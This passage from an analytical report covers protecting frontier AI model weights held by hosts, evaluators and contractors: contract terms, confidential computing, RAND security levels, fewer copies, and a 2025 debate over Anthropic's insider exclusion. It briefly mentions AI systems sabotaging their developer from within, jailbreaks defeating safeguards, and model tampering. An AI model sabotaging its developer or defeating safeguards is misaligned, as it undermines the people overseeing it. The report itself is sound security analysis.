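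To guard against theft, they recommend protected hardware, an environment that blocks file exports, session logs, staff screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To guard against stolen logins, they recommend hardware keys and a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins. They also want logins to expire automatically so that access doesn't outlast the project. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for nearly everything else, and they assign no control to the evaluator alone.

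That allocation changes what it means to hold a partner to the developer's standard. If researchers work with the weights inside the developer's environment, a firm with thirty employees has to vet its people, protect their logins and look after its notes, but it does not have to build its own SL3 defences. Developers have begun to set such terms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes what the company, after incidents in third-party environments, asked of every organisation testing certain pre-release models.

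The RUSI ratings rest on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Their proposed list of controls has no entry for tampering with the model, the main danger of the type of access they rate as riskiest. A developer also cannot simply reuse the ratings for a host, because they were made with a visiting evaluator in mind. They rate access to the computing infrastructure as only a medium risk for theft, and the route they name is a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A host owns the machine and has more direct methods.

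### Three partners, three sets of terms

Suppose a developer wants SL3 protection for a new model and has three partners. A cloud company will run the model from full copies of the weights. An evaluation firm will study the model's internal workings at AL3. A data contractor will have several thousand people grade the model's answers, with no access to the weights or internal workings. Developers keep such contracts private, so the terms below are illustrative and combine the standards, Anthropic's list and the RUSI controls.

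| Term | Host with full weights | Evaluator with deep access | Data contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Named data centres, on machines reserved for the developer | The developer's own environment, with no export of files | A web page for grading, with no account on the internal network |
| People | Screened staff, with two people present for any work on the machines | Screened, named researchers with hardware keys | Workers with verified identities and multi-factor logins |
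| Outgoing data | A cap enforced on the host's own network | Developer's check of results before they leave | Limits on the number of prompts, and a ban on training other models on the answers |
| Logs | Immediate copies to the developer, which the host cannot alter | Developer's record of each session | Developer's record of prompts and answers |
| Subcontractors | Same duties for landlords, guards and repair firms | None without consent | Same duties for staffing agencies |
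| Checks | Site visits at short notice and simulated attacks | Security assessment before access begins | Questionnaire and yearly spot checks |
| Incident notice | At once, on suspicion, with authority to cut the connection | Within hours, for breaches and for dangerous capabilities | Within a day |
| Exit | Destruction of keys, then of disks, with the developer watching | Automatic expiry of access and deletion of transcripts | Closure of accounts and deletion of instructions and data |

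The data contractor's terms are ordinary supplier security, nearly all of it familiar to any company that outsources customer support, but they still need care. Hurel and colleagues cite a contractor that left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in a folder open to anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a different lapse, in which contractors used models without the usual blocking filters from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic was responsible for running those filters, and a contract concerned only with the theft of weights would have missed the problem.

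Most of the evaluator's terms have precedents too. In American patent lawsuits, experts for one side often inspect the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection, under rules about what they may copy. The duty to report dangerous capabilities is newer and most resembles the practice of privately telling a software company about a flaw so that the company can fix it. But when an evaluator finds that a model can help design a weapon, the weights need better protection everywhere, including at the host.

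The host's contract would therefore have to allow the security standard to rise during its term. Moving from SL3 to SL4 requires isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data, which a host cannot install quickly. Commercial customers seldom have the right to demand a rebuild partway through a contract. A developer would need that right, or the right to withdraw the weights until the work is done.

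Defence contracting offers models for the screening, the site visits and the duties on subcontractors. It is harder to find a model for logs that the host cannot alter, because supplier contracts normally rely on the supplier's management to enforce their terms, and these logs are partly meant for detecting misconduct by that management. People disagree about whether a host's executives count as insiders. Compensation, the usual remedy for a breach of contract, is also inadequate because it cannot make leaked weights secret again. The government can inspect a contractor that does classified work, revoke its clearance and prosecute individuals. A developer can sue the host or leave, but leaving would take the model away from every customer the host serves until the developer found other machines.

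## The case for hosting weights on machines whose operator cannot read them

A contract can penalise a host whose staff copy readable weights, but confidential computing is designed to keep staff from obtaining readable weights at all. If the hardware works as intended, a bribed administrator who copies a server's memory gets only encrypted data, so the developer has much less reason to worry about how the host screens staff, writes policies or keeps logs.

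Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) make this case in *C8s*, which describes their employer Confidential.ai's design for running sensitive software on rented clusters of machines. They point out that a cloud engineer with enough privileges can still read weights from memory despite licensing agreements, compliance certificates and access controls. Methods for computing on data without decrypting it exist but are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The hardware therefore has to seal off the place where the weights are decrypted.

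Hosting weights on machines whose operator cannot read them would give the developer back control over access without making it buy data centres. It would also make deletion at the end of a contract more reliable, since a host that could never read the weights would have no decrypted copy to keep. Adding another host would be simpler too, because the developer could run the same automatic check on both instead of auditing a second set of staff rules.

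### From encrypted files to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out design principles, not a system Anthropic was already running. The protected part of the host's machine, called a trusted execution environment, can hold a single program or an entire virtual machine. The steps below combine their design with C8s.

| Step | What happens | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
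| 1. Build | Developer and host agree on the program that will run the model, and record its fingerprint | Whoever writes and compiles the program |
| 2. Encryption | Developer encrypts the weights and puts the files in the host's ordinary storage | Its own staff |
| 3. Start | Host starts the program in a protected environment | The processor's maker, such as Intel or AMD |
| 4. Attestation | Processor measures the software and signs a report | The maker's signing keys |
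| 5. Key release | Key service checks the report and sends the key | Whoever runs the key service or can change its rules |
| 6. Decryption | Program decrypts the weights inside protected memory | The program and every library it uses |
| 7. Transfer | Weights pass to the AI chips over an encrypted link | The AI chips' maker, such as Nvidia |

The program in step 1 contains no secrets because it only loads and runs whatever model it receives, so both companies can read its source code. But whoever compiles the code could add a function that leaks the weights. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each company compiles the same source and checks that the results match.

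The fingerprint is a short number computed from the program's files, and changing any file changes it. When the host starts the program, the processor computes the fingerprint again and includes it in the signed report (the attestation). The protected environment also generates a new pair of keys and puts the public one in the report. The key service uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, so the host can pass the encrypted key along but cannot read it.

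In C8s, a verifier approves a machine only after confirming that the signing key traces back to the chip's maker, the signature is valid, the fingerprint is on an approved list, the firmware is recent enough, and the report answers a fresh challenge and is not a replay. None of these checks shows which building the machine is in. If an executive at the host redirected a new installation to a different machine, as Habryka fears, that machine could still pass, but the executive would then have to break into the chip to get the weights.

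The transfer in step 7 needs its own protection because the accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, are separate from the main processor. Recent Nvidia accelerators can produce their own attestation and receive the weights encrypted. A developer can attach an accelerator without these features to the protected environment, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

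### Who can release the key

The arrangement fails if the host can get the key another way. The host's own cloud is the most convenient place to run the key service because it has ready-made tools for checking attestations, but running it there defeats the purpose by giving the host physical and network access to the service. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the service's rules and grant itself the key.

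A developer can instead run the key service on its own server. This takes the key away from the host, but the developer has to build a secure service, connect it to the host over an outside network and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that software could release the key to a malicious program.

The strictest option puts the key service inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. This design is awkward to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage, so the service would have to stay running to keep its keys.

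C8s lets the owner of the weights keep the key. By default, the owner's service itself checks the hardware's report and can refuse to release the key, and the C8s verifier passes along only an encrypted key. Many cloud key services cannot work this way, so C8s has a fallback in which the verifier briefly holds the unencrypted key in protected memory. In this fallback, an intruder in the verifier could take every key that passed through it.

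Developers also have to withdraw approval from old software. If they fix a flaw in the program that loads the model but leave the old version's fingerprint on the approved list, an attacker can run the old version, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

### Amazon's Nitro system

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched its Nitro system in 2017. Nitro moves storage and networking onto cards that Amazon designed, separate from the main processor, and uses a small hypervisor that nobody can log in to. AWS says that no person or system has any way to read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which can access customer data. The drawback is that engineers cannot investigate some rare faults on the live machine and have to reproduce them on separate equipment. AWSInsider (2024) reported that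 AWS makes the same no-access claim about data that customers send to accelerators, including AWS's own Trainium chips.

Amazon has since added ways to check parts of this. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) dates attestation for ordinary virtual machines to 2025 and the Nitro Isolation Engine to 2026. The engine is a small component that controls all access to customers' memory, and Amazon has a 330,000-line machine-checked proof that the engine keeps virtual machines apart. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct. Amazon launched the engine on machines with its Graviton5 processor, so a developer cannot assume that the proof applies to the accelerator machines that serve its model.

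Nitro also requires a different kind of trust from C8s. In C8s, Intel or AMD vouches for a machine that another company operates, whereas Amazon designs Nitro's hardware, writes its hypervisor and runs the data centre. Outside reviewers have examined the design, but a developer still depends on Amazon as a company, even if it no longer depends on each administrator. Wilson, an AWS vice president, acknowledges this and lists among the talk's themes that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

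The no-access claim protects the customer renting the virtual machine against the staff who run the infrastructure. On Bedrock, that customer is the Amazon team that owns the accounts, so the claim alone does not keep that team away from the weights. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that lock out a customer's own staff, and Amazon could apply the same method to Bedrock.

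### Nvidia's confidential modes

Nvidia's H100 generation of accelerators introduced a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerator and disables tools that could reveal the contents of memory. The largest models need several accelerators at once, and the newer Blackwell generation can also encrypt the links between accelerators in a server. Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026 and has since put into production, encrypts every connection across a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, as VentureBeat reported.

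In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found a gap in the Blackwell design. On the eight-accelerator server they tested, the host still runs the software that controls the switches between accelerators, and the customer's attestation does not cover that software or the routes it sets. Encryption on the links should limit what a wrong route could expose, but the customer cannot check that the host configured the switches properly.

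Asad and colleagues say Nvidia encrypts the accelerator's own memory, while Yin and Wang say the hardware blocks outside access without encrypting the contents. Yin and Wang's measurements fit their account better, since calculations inside the accelerator ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Either method should stop an administrator who has only software access.

Nvidia has also published a design for running closed models on customers' own machines. The model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only after attestation. The design hides the weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from the developer. This would suit a bank or ministry that wanted a model on its own premises, but it would put the weights in a building where the developer has no staff.

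### Hardware built only for weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts in industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a more ambitious device, the secure weight module (SWM), eighth. Gekker works for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers.

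Even the best current confidential computing systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. An SWM would instead store the weights and do all the model's computation inside a single tamper-resistant device. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would accept only a few commands, such as running the model on a given input. In one proposed layout, the manufacturer builds a store that accepts the weights once, and fixed circuits feed them to the computation with no path to the outside. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. Engineers might be able to prove that such a simple device is secure, whereas proving this for an ordinary processor is probably impractical.

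Nobody has built an SWM. Banks and others already use tamper-resistant modules to guard encryption keys, but those contain simple chips, and an SWM would have to enclose something close to a full accelerator. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and they put the complete module several years away. They suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. Even a perfect SWM would not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

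RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes isolating a whole facility. Its purpose-built SL5 data centres would have strict internal partitions and hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A developer could not get this isolation by changing a setting on a rented server.

### Speed and adoption

The slowdown from confidential computing now looks manageable for a developer willing to adapt its software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same server with protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection reduced output per second by about 1.5% on four accelerators and 3% on eight. With standard software, the loss was 30% to 40%.

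The gap between those results comes from communication. Each command to the accelerator took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that sent about 181 commands separately for each step of generating text, a step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. Bundling the commands into one reduced that ratio to 1.04.

Yin and Wang found larger losses, of 13% to 27%, on a faster Blackwell server before they changed the software. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Loading a large open model took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote. They also found that a faster accelerator can increase the relative loss, because the delay for each transfer stays the same while everything else speeds up.

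To maintain the same output, a developer serving a model on 100,000 accelerators would need about 3,100 more at a 3% loss and about 37,000 more at a 27% loss, so the software work clearly pays for itself at that scale. But both teams work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran most of their main tests only once. Neither team measured a model spread across several servers.

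Adoption of confidential computing is further along for the hardware than for frontier models. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft and CoreWeave. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues reported that OpenAI was working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring the technology to everyday model serving. They still saw a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems, which require engineers to manage keys at scale and investigate incidents without looking inside the protected environment.

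### Whom the developer still has to trust

Security still depends on the host even when everything works. Asad and colleagues distrust the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor, but trust it as the physical host that installs and cables the machines. They acknowledge that one company usually fills both roles. Their design assumes that nobody at the host will probe the memory connections, swap a memory module or use a debugging port, although researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on current hardware.

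This may still be a good trade. A rogue administrator can misuse a login from anywhere, while a physical attack takes equipment, skill and time beside the machine. The developer could drop many contract terms about administrators and keep those about people who can open a server, such as requirements for screening, two-person work and site visits. It would still have to trust the technicians, guards and repair firms, many of whom may work for the host's subcontractors.

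This approach makes security depend more on the chip makers. A malicious chip maker, or an attacker who obtained its signing keys, could forge attestations and obtain the weights. Asad and colleagues accept this risk, but argue that relying on a chip maker is still better than relying on a chip maker and a cloud company's entire staff. But every host that uses the same chips shares the risk, so spreading copies across several clouds would not reduce it.

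The verifier that checks everything else must also be checked. In C8s, a person checks its attestation by hand when the system first starts, and every later approval depends on that check. An attacker who stole the verifier's signing key could impersonate approved software inside the cluster, but the weights would remain safe in the default arrangement because the owner's key service checks the hardware's report independently.

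Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it has bugs. An attacker who found a flaw in the software that runs the model could use it to send the weights out of the protected environment, so limiting outgoing data remains useful. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's own confidential product, also warns of side-channel attacks and notes that the infrastructure operator can still stop the service. A shutdown would hurt the developer's customers but would not expose the weights.

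The developer's own key management may become the easiest target, because a thief who took over the account that controls key release would not need to attack the host's hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that their design protects weights only while the model is answering users, and that an insecure backup could undo that protection. Training normally leaves readable weights on the developer's storage. The developer can destroy those files once it has an encrypted copy, or train the model inside a protected environment so that its staff never have a readable copy. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10% to 13% for protected training on eight accelerators, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run uses.

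## The case for fewer copies and fewer partners

Even when hardware hides the weights from the host, the developer relies on the chip maker and on everyone who can open the server. It can reduce that reliance by sending the weights to fewer places. The argument for doing so rests on Habryka's premise, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that weight security is "at most as good as" that of the compute providers. If the weakest host sets the level of protection, adding a host can lower that level but cannot raise it. When Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude alongside Amazon and Google, Habryka guessed that more attackers could now reach the weights, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be the least secure of the three, though he was not at all confident of this.

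The natural remedy is to share the weights less. RAND supports this on practical grounds, calling centralisation of the copies on a limited number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other protections. Habryka did not propose sharing less. His suggestions were about the wording of Anthropic's policy, and he wrote that he did not know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world.

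Dropping a partner and cutting the number of copies have different effects. If a host runs forty data centres to the same standard, removing the weights from thirty of them gives a thief fewer buildings to try but leaves the remaining copies no better protected. Cuts raise the minimum level of protection only when they remove the developer's least secure host or site. Fewer copies help mainly by making expensive protection affordable. A developer might pay for a separate guarded room in each of three data centres, but probably not in each of a hundred.

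### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND's measures on storage become harder to reconcile with ordinary cloud hosting from SL3 upwards.

| Level | Where and how to keep the weights | Ordinary cloud deployment across many regions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in standard cloud data centres, with a log of access | Meets it |
| SL2 | "Exclusively on servers", with a system that prevents or finds stray copies | Can meet it if the developer tracks every copy |
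| SL3 | In "a small number of centrally managed locations", on a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data and on machines that no other organisation shares | Fails on the network and probably on the number of locations; can meet the rule on machines by using whole servers |
| SL4 | Only in setups "physically separate from the external world", with a room of their own and hardware limits on everything sent out | Fails; RAND suspects it would take a "boutique" service |
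| SL5 | On a "completely isolated network", or inside tamper-proof devices built for AI models | Fails |

RAND's example of a dedicated network at SL3 is GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government work. Amazon already offers several families of models there, so a host can meet this requirement with existing facilities. The rule on guards is harder to meet, because RAND wants the developer or a high-end security firm to handle physical security rather than the building's owner. Cloud companies usually arrange security for their own data centres, so on a strict reading most cloud sites would fail SL3 however good their guards were.

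RAND also writes that "no third-party service has access to the weights" at SL3. This presumably refers to outside software and support services, since the same level permits cloud storage and so can hardly exclude the host. At SL4 the ban on third parties extends to the protected setup itself. A developer could still rent the building, but the host's technicians would have to stay out of the room unless RAND allowed an exception for them.

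RAND limits the number of people with access to the weights as well as the places that hold them. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Every new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. These caps apply to users of the developer's software, so they do not limit how many of a host's technicians can open the machine.

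RAND suggests three ways of letting people use the weights without being able to walk off with them:

- The first is to allow only functions that the security team has approved, such as sending in text and getting text back. The team has to think about repeated use, because a harmless-looking function that reads one weight at a time can read them all.
- The second lets researchers run any code they like but limits what comes out, for instance to one gigabyte per person per month.
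- The third puts researchers in a room with an isolated network and no way of bringing in storage devices.

The monthly quota gives less protection as more people have one. In RAND's example of 50 accounts, an attacker who controlled all of them could take 50 gigabytes a month. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 months at that rate, but RAND warns that a version compressed to four bits per weight may work nearly as well. If the original used sixteen bits, the compressed copy would take only five months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of its files.

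At SL4, a hardware limit applies to all data leaving the protected setup, including answers to customers. RAND gives the example of 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says the figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 260 English words a second without compression. A chatbot writing 40 words a second to each user could serve six or seven people at once. RAND allows many protected setups, which can be as small as a single machine, but a commercial service would exceed the limit on almost any machine it used.

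This is a problem for anyone who wants to serve a popular model from a few large sites. A site with more customers must send out more data, so the developer has to set a higher limit for the site as a whole. Separate limits on each machine would help. The experts disagreed sharply about output limits too. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

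### Sites built for the highest levels

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft for the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer would have to build, covering the measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and new hardware. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

In this design, the weights of the most sensitive models stay in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on outgoing data. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted storage devices under guard. The enclaves sit inside a larger network, also cut off from the internet, where staff and AI models can run experiments without direct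 access to the weights.

The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They would be shielded against radio emissions and usually have no windows. Two fully vetted people would have to be present at all times. Commercial data centres seldom go this far. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions.

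Some staff can work away from the isolated machines. In 2025 Thiergart warned that developers would struggle to get their engineers to move to the desert. The draft allows offices in places such as San Francisco to join the network over encrypted links if they meet the same building rules.

The design does not allow for public customers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research, which they think would earn more from internal research than from sales. They concede that the limits between sites might make it impossible to train one model across several of them. RAND's proposal for SL5 inference data centres is more ambitious in one respect, because it is meant to keep a model available to outside users.

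A developer that wants an SL4 room from a cloud provider has no established specification to put in the contract. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The US government has begun work on one, and in July 2026 it released a draft, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses threats and gaps and makes some basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop that month lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework, so several candidates are now in circulation.

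### What help the state could give

Thiergart thinks companies can reach SL4 without a joint effort with government, but not SL5. RAND likewise expects SL5 to require help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues argue more broadly that no company can handle state attackers alone, and their experts ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance. The paper discloses that Gekker's employer could gain business from such partnerships.

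According to Thiergart and colleagues, a private company can check references and criminal records, but it may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to find a recruit trained by a foreign intelligence service. They add that government contractors, unlike ordinary companies, can get encryption equipment certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and can use a government programme for trusted chip manufacturing.

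Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on model weights, thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without US government support. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes three stages. Agencies would first study whether such a centre is feasible. They would then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. These sites could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter to test them.

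The case for state help is fairly strong where the state has something companies cannot buy, such as intelligence on foreign spies, but weaker for state ownership of the buildings that hold the weights. A developer that moved its weights from three cloud companies to one government site would have fewer partners, but the remaining partner would have police powers and its own interest in the model. Thiergart also warns that American security clearances take too long for AI companies and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens.

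### What concentration would cost

Slower service is probably the smallest drawback of keeping fewer copies. A signal takes at least 0.17 seconds to travel through optical fibre from London to Sydney and back, which hardly matters when a model takes several seconds to write an answer. The delay matters more for spoken conversation, or for an AI agent that exchanges hundreds of messages with a program on the customer's computer.

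Legal limits on where data may go are harder to get around. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three ways to process a request: in one region, within a wider area such as Europe, or anywhere in the world. Amazon recommends the first for customers with strict single-region rules, the second for those whose data must remain in a particular area, and the third for those who mainly want to save money. A developer that kept all its copies at one American site could serve the third group, but only those customers in the first two whose rules allow their data to be processed there. With one site each in America, Europe and Asia, it could serve much more of the second group and still have far fewer copies than if it used every available region.

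Developers do not publish the figures needed to estimate the revenue they would lose by using fewer hosts. They would probably lose much of it because some customers buy models through the cloud company they already use, and because a few sites may not have enough chips to meet demand. Dropping hosts also weakens the developer's bargaining position. The last host could raise its prices or refuse an audit, knowing that the developer had nowhere else ready to run its model.

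A single site can also fail or be sabotaged. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region disrupted services around the world for much of a day. Recovery could take longer at SL5, because RAND would forbid engineers to connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault. Thiergart argues that if AI systems come to do most AI research, rivals will have strong reasons to sabotage each other's systems, and a developer might never make up the lost time. A second site protects against that, but it adds another copy to guard.

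Outside testing would suffer because RAND's stricter levels keep third parties away from the weights. Testers could still send prompts or have the developer run approved code for them. But RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights and don't fit any of its three options. Somebody would have to rewrite those tools, or the testers would have to work in the developer's isolated room.

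The most serious objection is that concentration gives a few people more control over who may use a powerful model. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security concerns it did not define, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access to Mythos, while some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept theirs, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). About two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

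Having several hosts did not prevent any of this, because the order went to the developer. The episode is therefore weak evidence against having fewer sites. But it shows how readily a government may use its power over a model, and that power would be greater if the government also owned the only building where the model ran.

### Keeping only the most capable models at a few sites

A developer could avoid many of these drawbacks by keeping its most capable models at a few well-protected sites and distributing the others as widely as it does now. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach in their draft, which requires enclaves only for models above a chosen capability level. It works best for models that only the developer's own staff use, because restricting those models loses no customers.

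No frontier developer appears to have announced such a policy for its hosts in 2026. Anthropic came closest, but it divided its models by user. In June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards. Later that month, The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access to the more restricted Mythos 5. A short customer list limits who can send prompts to a model, but it doesn't limit how many data centres hold the model's weights.

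The division also has to separate the weights. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) presented Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with safeguards. If the two models share most of their weights, a thief who stole Fable 5 from an ordinary data centre and removed its safeguards might have something close to Mythos without needing access to any site that held it. A developer that wanted to protect its best model this way would have to distribute one that was less capable even without safeguards, and decide which model to restrict before sending out the first copy.

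## Whether a partner's staff count as insiders

A developer has to decide whom its security should stop before it can write a host's contract or choose which sites to give up. Companies usually start by distinguishing insiders, who already have legitimate access, from outsiders, who have to break in. Assumption 2 in the research on security strategy is that the organisation's boundary separates the two groups, but this leaves it unclear which group a host's technician belongs to. In November 2025, Habryka and two Anthropic employees argued publicly about where such people belong and whether Anthropic was keeping its security commitment.

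### Whom Anthropic promised to stop

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights under the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard covers the criminals, terrorists and "corporate espionage teams" that Habryka quoted, as well as hacktivists, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and the skill to build new attacks on unknown software flaws.

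In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic also said it would guard against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". The term describes a person's access rather than their skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour on such a system would count as sophisticated.

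This exclusion dates from 14 May 2025. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. It gives two reasons in the policy's changelog. First, the danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The "relatively small number of employees" able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. Second, the main worry about automated AI research was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally requires no theft.

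The argument about weapons is reasonable only if few people could steal the weights, because a single thief who publishes them gives everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic counted employees, but if the exclusion also covers people at the companies that host its models, the number is larger and includes people Anthropic did not choose.

### The exchange of November 2025

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka compared this list of attackers with the way Anthropic distributes Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have a corporate espionage team, and a senior executive could give that team access to the machines running Claude. If physical access is enough to extract the weights, which depends on the hardware, Anthropic was not protected against an attacker it had named. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He objected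 to the hosting arrangement because it didn't match what the policy promised, not because he thought it especially reckless.

When Clinton replied that the same protections applied in every cloud, Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. If so, he said, he would agree that Anthropic was in compliance. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. This is a different defence from his first, because a developer can apply the same protections in every cloud and still have none that would stop a host's management.

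Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, likewise considered the case out of scope because of the May update. He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. The text supports this reading well, since the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", the changelog uses the word "employees", and the policy covers partners in a separate clause on third-party environments. He also thought the exclusion for about ten highly capable groups did not apply, because a host's team would not need a state's backing or an unknown software flaw.

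He then took Karnofsky's reading to an extreme. If a rival's chief executive counts as an insider, he argued, Anthropic could send that person unencrypted weights in return for a promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy. This goes too far, because Anthropic had promised to stop criminals, who could steal the weights from the rival. But the example shows how much the exclusion could cover if access alone made someone an insider.

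### How likely a theft by the host is

Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where executives committed fraud for what he considered a smaller gain.

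On Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that the damage to Microsoft if it were caught stealing Claude would far exceed any gain, and that the executives would go to prison. Habryka asked what would follow if 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, the theft raised its chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the risk of discovery was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would pay only if discovery cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. A loss that small is conceivable for a company with many other businesses, but the calculation leaves out the prison sentences, which matter most to the person ordering the theft.

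The low probability is a good reason for Anthropic to spend its security budget elsewhere, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was keeping its commitment. Anthropic had promised protection against certain kinds of attacker and had not limited the promise to those likely to try. As Habryka pointed out, it is also odd to promise protection against corporate spies but exclude those at the companies with the most to gain from a rival's weights.

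### Fifty people or three thousand

Karnofsky defended his reading by citing a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He thought it natural to treat everyone with authorised access as one group. His reasons were that such people are hard to defend against, and that extra protection brings limited benefit because a company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. This argument is less convincing for a host, which hires and vets its own technicians and may not know which of its machines a developer considers most sensitive.

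Habryka next objected to the number of people the exclusion would cover. He had understood it to be some 50 to 100, but thought it would be 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's reading. He did not explain how he arrived at either figure. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access, and replied that people inside Anthropic would outnumber any outsiders under the definition. Habryka answered that authorisation was not the issue, relying on the footnote, which refers to access to the systems, not to the weights.

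Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote said something else. The discussion had by then produced three meanings of "sophisticated insider", with different consequences for a host's staff.

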